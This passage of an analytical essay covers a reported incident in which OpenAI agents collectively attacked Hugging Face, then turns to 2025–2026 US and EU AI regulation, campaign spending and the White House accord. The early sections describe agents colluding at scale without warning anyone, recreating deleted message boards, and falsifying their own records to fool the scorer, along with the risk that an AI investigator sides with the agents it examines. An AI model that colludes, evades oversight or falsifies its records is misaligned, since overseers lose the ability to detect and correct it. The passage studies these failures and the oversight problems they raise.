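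If each of the 1,200 agents had decided independently and had even a 1% chance of warning someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. So either the agents were extremely unlikely to warn anyone, or their decisions were closely linked. Linked decisions are probably at least part of the explanation, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single OpenAI research model, the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents had read one another's messages.

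For the same reason, the incident is weak evidence about agents that work for rivals. All the agents came from one developer and were taking the same test, and one agent's success did not make another's less likely. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned during training to collaborate with other agents in some situations. A tenant's agent and a landlord's agent would have opposite goals and might come from different companies. Anthropic's trading agents had opposing goals and did compete, even though they came from one company.

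The incident is stronger evidence against relying on many copies of one model to police each other. It also shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale before people notice, and that separating them once may not be enough. Platformer reported that after OpenAI found and deleted some of the agents' message boards, the agents recreated them. A more informative experiment would use agents from several developers, give them users with opposing interests, and let them communicate privately. Researchers could then see whether the agents bargained on their users' behalf or made a deal at their users' expense.

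### Using AI to investigate AI

The investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators couldn't have read all of this in their six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often accepted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Some of the records were also unreliable because agents had experimented with falsifying their own records to fool the scorer. About 7% of the records contained small tests of this. Greenblatt said he had no strong reason to suspect sabotage by the AI assistants this time, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports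 he expects this to change.

Having several AI developers could help here, because a model from another company would be less likely to share the attackers' flaws or to side with them. But OpenAI might not want to send a competitor records that reveal how its models work, and it removed some details from the published report to protect its intellectual property. Investigators could avoid this problem by running another developer's open-weight model on OpenAI's machines. They could also have two different models read the same records, then check by hand where the models disagreed.

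The investigators still needed permission to see the records and enough computing power to read them. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, agreed with them on the questions they would answer, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators thought OpenAI had been very forthcoming, and said that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their editing decisions. A less cooperative company could have refused them access.

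## The contest over AI rules in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI set the terms on which outsiders could investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A law could take that decision away from the company. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, state legislators, the Trump administration and voters fought over what such laws should require and who should write them. The fight is a useful test of the claim that checks and balances emerge when competing interests all have powerful AI, because some of the strongest companies wanted different rules and their backers spent heavily against one another.

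### Washington against the states

Much of the fight was about whether federal law should preempt, or override, state law. The technology industry wants one national standard and says that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. At a December debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

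The industry lost the first big vote in July 2025, when the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, 99 to 1. States enacted 131 AI laws that year, according to a count by the technology trade group CCIA cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC, a civil liberties group, argues that neither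 the president nor the FTC has this power.

The pressure worked in some states anyway:

| State | Rule | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | A 2024 law with safety and testing requirements | The state replaced it with a law based on notices after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled |
| Utah | A bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days | It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" |
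| Connecticut | A broad AI law | The governor signed it although CCIA had asked him to veto it |

Fiefia had written the Utah bill. Four months after the White House letter, he challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to introduce the bill again.

Some states had already gone further. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic backed two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside assessment of AI. A company may support such a bill because it is sensible or because it costs little to obey. Auditors also have some reason not to upset the companies that choose and pay them.

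In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, which leaves out nearly everyone except the largest laboratories. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal law gave companies 30 days to report an incident, for example, Utah could still require a report within 15. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

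### Money on both sides

The two main AI funding networks in the 2026 elections were built around super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First's included Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives their results in races for Congress, with two of Leading the Future's contests still undecided:

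| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, since it gave to many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had been certain to win and only one of the other eight had won, its success rate would still have been 85%. Its riskier bets went badly. Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat her party normally holds easily.

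Its best-known victory was in a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him. This was the most expensive direct contest between the two networks, but the result doesn't show that the $8 million made the difference.

Defeating one legislator can also influence others who never face an attack. If 100 legislators each think they have a one-in-20 chance of being next, some may drop AI bills they would otherwise have introduced. Leading the Future would spend nothing to stop those bills, and the bills would not appear in any record of votes or spending. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the network aimed to intimidate legislators, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For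 'Leading The Future'*.

But the attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. The network also spent over $2 million in Florida on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

Meta spent mostly on state politics. It put $65 million into four super PACs but got $25 million back in July and August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. The remaining $40 million is still a lot for state elections, where a few million dollars can dominate a race.

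Ada Briceño, a union leader, led her main Democratic rival for a seat in California's legislature in April 2026, according to her own polling. Business groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, mostly with money from Airbnb, Meta, Google and a cryptocurrency billionaire. Two card rooms spent $500,000 to help her, but she lost. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) reports that technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the state's legislative races and that almost all of their favoured candidates won.

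This was a much better result than the industry had in close national races, and it came in the state where most leading laboratories are based. One possible reason is that advertising has more effect in a legislative primary, because few people follow it and party labels don't help them choose between two Democrats. Two of the largest groups also said they weren't promoting any particular issue. Schattschneider would probably have recognised the advantage of keeping voters from noticing a conflict over AI. How the new legislators will vote on AI is still unknown, and candidates can accept the industry's help and later disagree with it, as Donalds did.

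Elsewhere, candidates wanted to talk about AI. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies accountable, costing perhaps $60 million in total. The group had found only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to emphasise the message's success. But an NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres.

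Democrats won both houses of Congress. It is hard to say how much AI contributed, because they were running against an unpopular president and won many races in which AI was a minor issue. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. In the exit poll, however, 56% said AI and data centres were at least a major factor. People may say yes when a pollster asks about AI even if they thought little about it when choosing a candidate.

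### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It grew out of a conversation at a state dinner the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports from Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the accord and sent a draft to the other executives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win their support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

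The one-page accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they break into other systems, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess these safeguards, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the whole process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies also agreed to develop industry standards, which might later become law.

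The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire auditors by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. But the accord has no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it, although their leaders attended the White House lunch.

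Six companies whose executives already knew one another agreed on a page of text within a week, as Olson would have expected. Millions of people might want tougher terms, but none of them was at the lunch to ask for an auditor that the companies could not choose.

None of the four layers limits how quickly companies develop AI. In an AP-NORC poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", and eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he considers AI vital to national interests, and Zuckerberg fears that delay would help China.

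People who want to slow down AI can answer that audits do little if a company releases its next model before anyone acts on the last report. The poll does not show how many people would accept the drawbacks of a slowdown, though, such as waiting longer for a medical discovery. Some candidates called for pauses on new data centres, which could slow AI indirectly, but if one town refuses a data centre, the company may just build it in another.

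### Regulators who can demand answers

The FTC has more power over the companies than the accord does. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. The subpoenas demand records of safety incidents and safeguards, and the FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. If the companies misled customers about safety, the FTC can sue them.

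The FTC's independence is less certain. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* points out that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House AI task force. Task force members have been negotiating with the same companies over the accord. The states offer a partial safeguard against a weak federal investigation. The day before the subpoenas became public, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws.

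The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks their agents had carried out. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information.

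The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales, which would be $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion a year. But the Act exempts some research done before a product goes on sale, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission would therefore probably have to argue that the companies failed in their separate duty to assess the risks of developing such models. It had not fined either company by early December.

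### Two readings of the same events

A pluralist can point to many checks. Senators stopped the ban on state AI laws, and Connecticut's governor ignored the industry's objections. Anthropic spent money against the side that OpenAI's president funded, and OpenAI employees opposed him too. Voters elected a Congress that is more likely to question the companies, and regulators on two continents started asking for the companies' records. Nobody planned this combination of checks, and no company got everything it wanted.

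That reading is hard to reconcile with how little the companies had to change. By December, the clearest new national commitment was a voluntary page that one of them had drafted. Colorado weakened its law before a judge had considered it. The two rival super PAC networks had a real disagreement about regulation, but both promoted AI and relied largely on technology money, so voters who wanted much slower development had no sponsor of similar size.

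If this is regulatory capture, Stigler would have expected it, since the regulated companies shaped the rules while the public got promises. Gazetteer SF's *Asshole shrugged* argued this more bluntly, citing Meta's $65 million and calling Zuckerberg himself the "extreme concentration of power" that his own essay warned about.

Regulatory capture does not explain very well the 99 to 1 vote, why the industry still had no national law overriding the states after more than a year with a friendly White House, or why Anthropic paid for candidates who wanted to regulate it. Capture could still explain Anthropic's spending if the company expects strict rules to hurt its competitors more. An audit programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 4% for one earning $500 million. However, the Utah bill reserved its heaviest duties for companies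 earning at least $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act exempts developers of smaller models. Those thresholds protect most small competitors, though they might discourage a medium-sized one from growing.

Many of the federal results have a simpler explanation, which is that stopping a law in Washington is much easier than passing one. If a bill has an independent 60% chance of getting past each of the House, the Senate and the president, it becomes law only 22% of the time. The industry needed a new law to override the states and couldn't get one. Supporters of strict federal rules now have the same problem. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

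This fits what Baumgartner's team found about lobbying. The blocked ban is also weaker evidence for balance than it first appears, because companies can continue as before in states that haven't used the power they kept.

One case cannot show what would have happened without the spending or with a more popular president. It also cannot show whether the same checks would work against a company with superintelligence, since the companies in this contest still needed customers, court approval and permission to build data centres. Several of the most important outcomes are still undecided, including the FRONTIER Act, the FTC investigation and the European proceedings, so any judgement now about which side won could be wrong by the summer.

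### Who managed to organise

There is little sign that AI tools changed who could take part. The most effective groups could already organise before chatbots existed, such as political parties, companies, state officials and residents who did not want a data centre nearby. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws, but they already held office and had staff. Some opponents of data centres may have used a chatbot to read a planning application or draft an objection, but nobody seems to have measured how often they did or whether it affected a vote.

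Olson's theory can explain the campaigns against data centres even if AI did nothing to help them. A town is much smaller than a nation, and its residents can see the building and worry about their electricity bills. The harm from a badly tested model is spread over far more people, most of whom won't know about it until something goes wrong. Personal agents could help most with this kind of harm, but the 2026 elections provide no clear example of them doing so.

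Brockman had good reason to take OpenAI employees' objections to his donation seriously. They are a fairly small group, they work at the same company, and OpenAI would struggle to replace them. Most members of the public don't have this leverage, and the employees would have less of it if OpenAI's AI could do their research.
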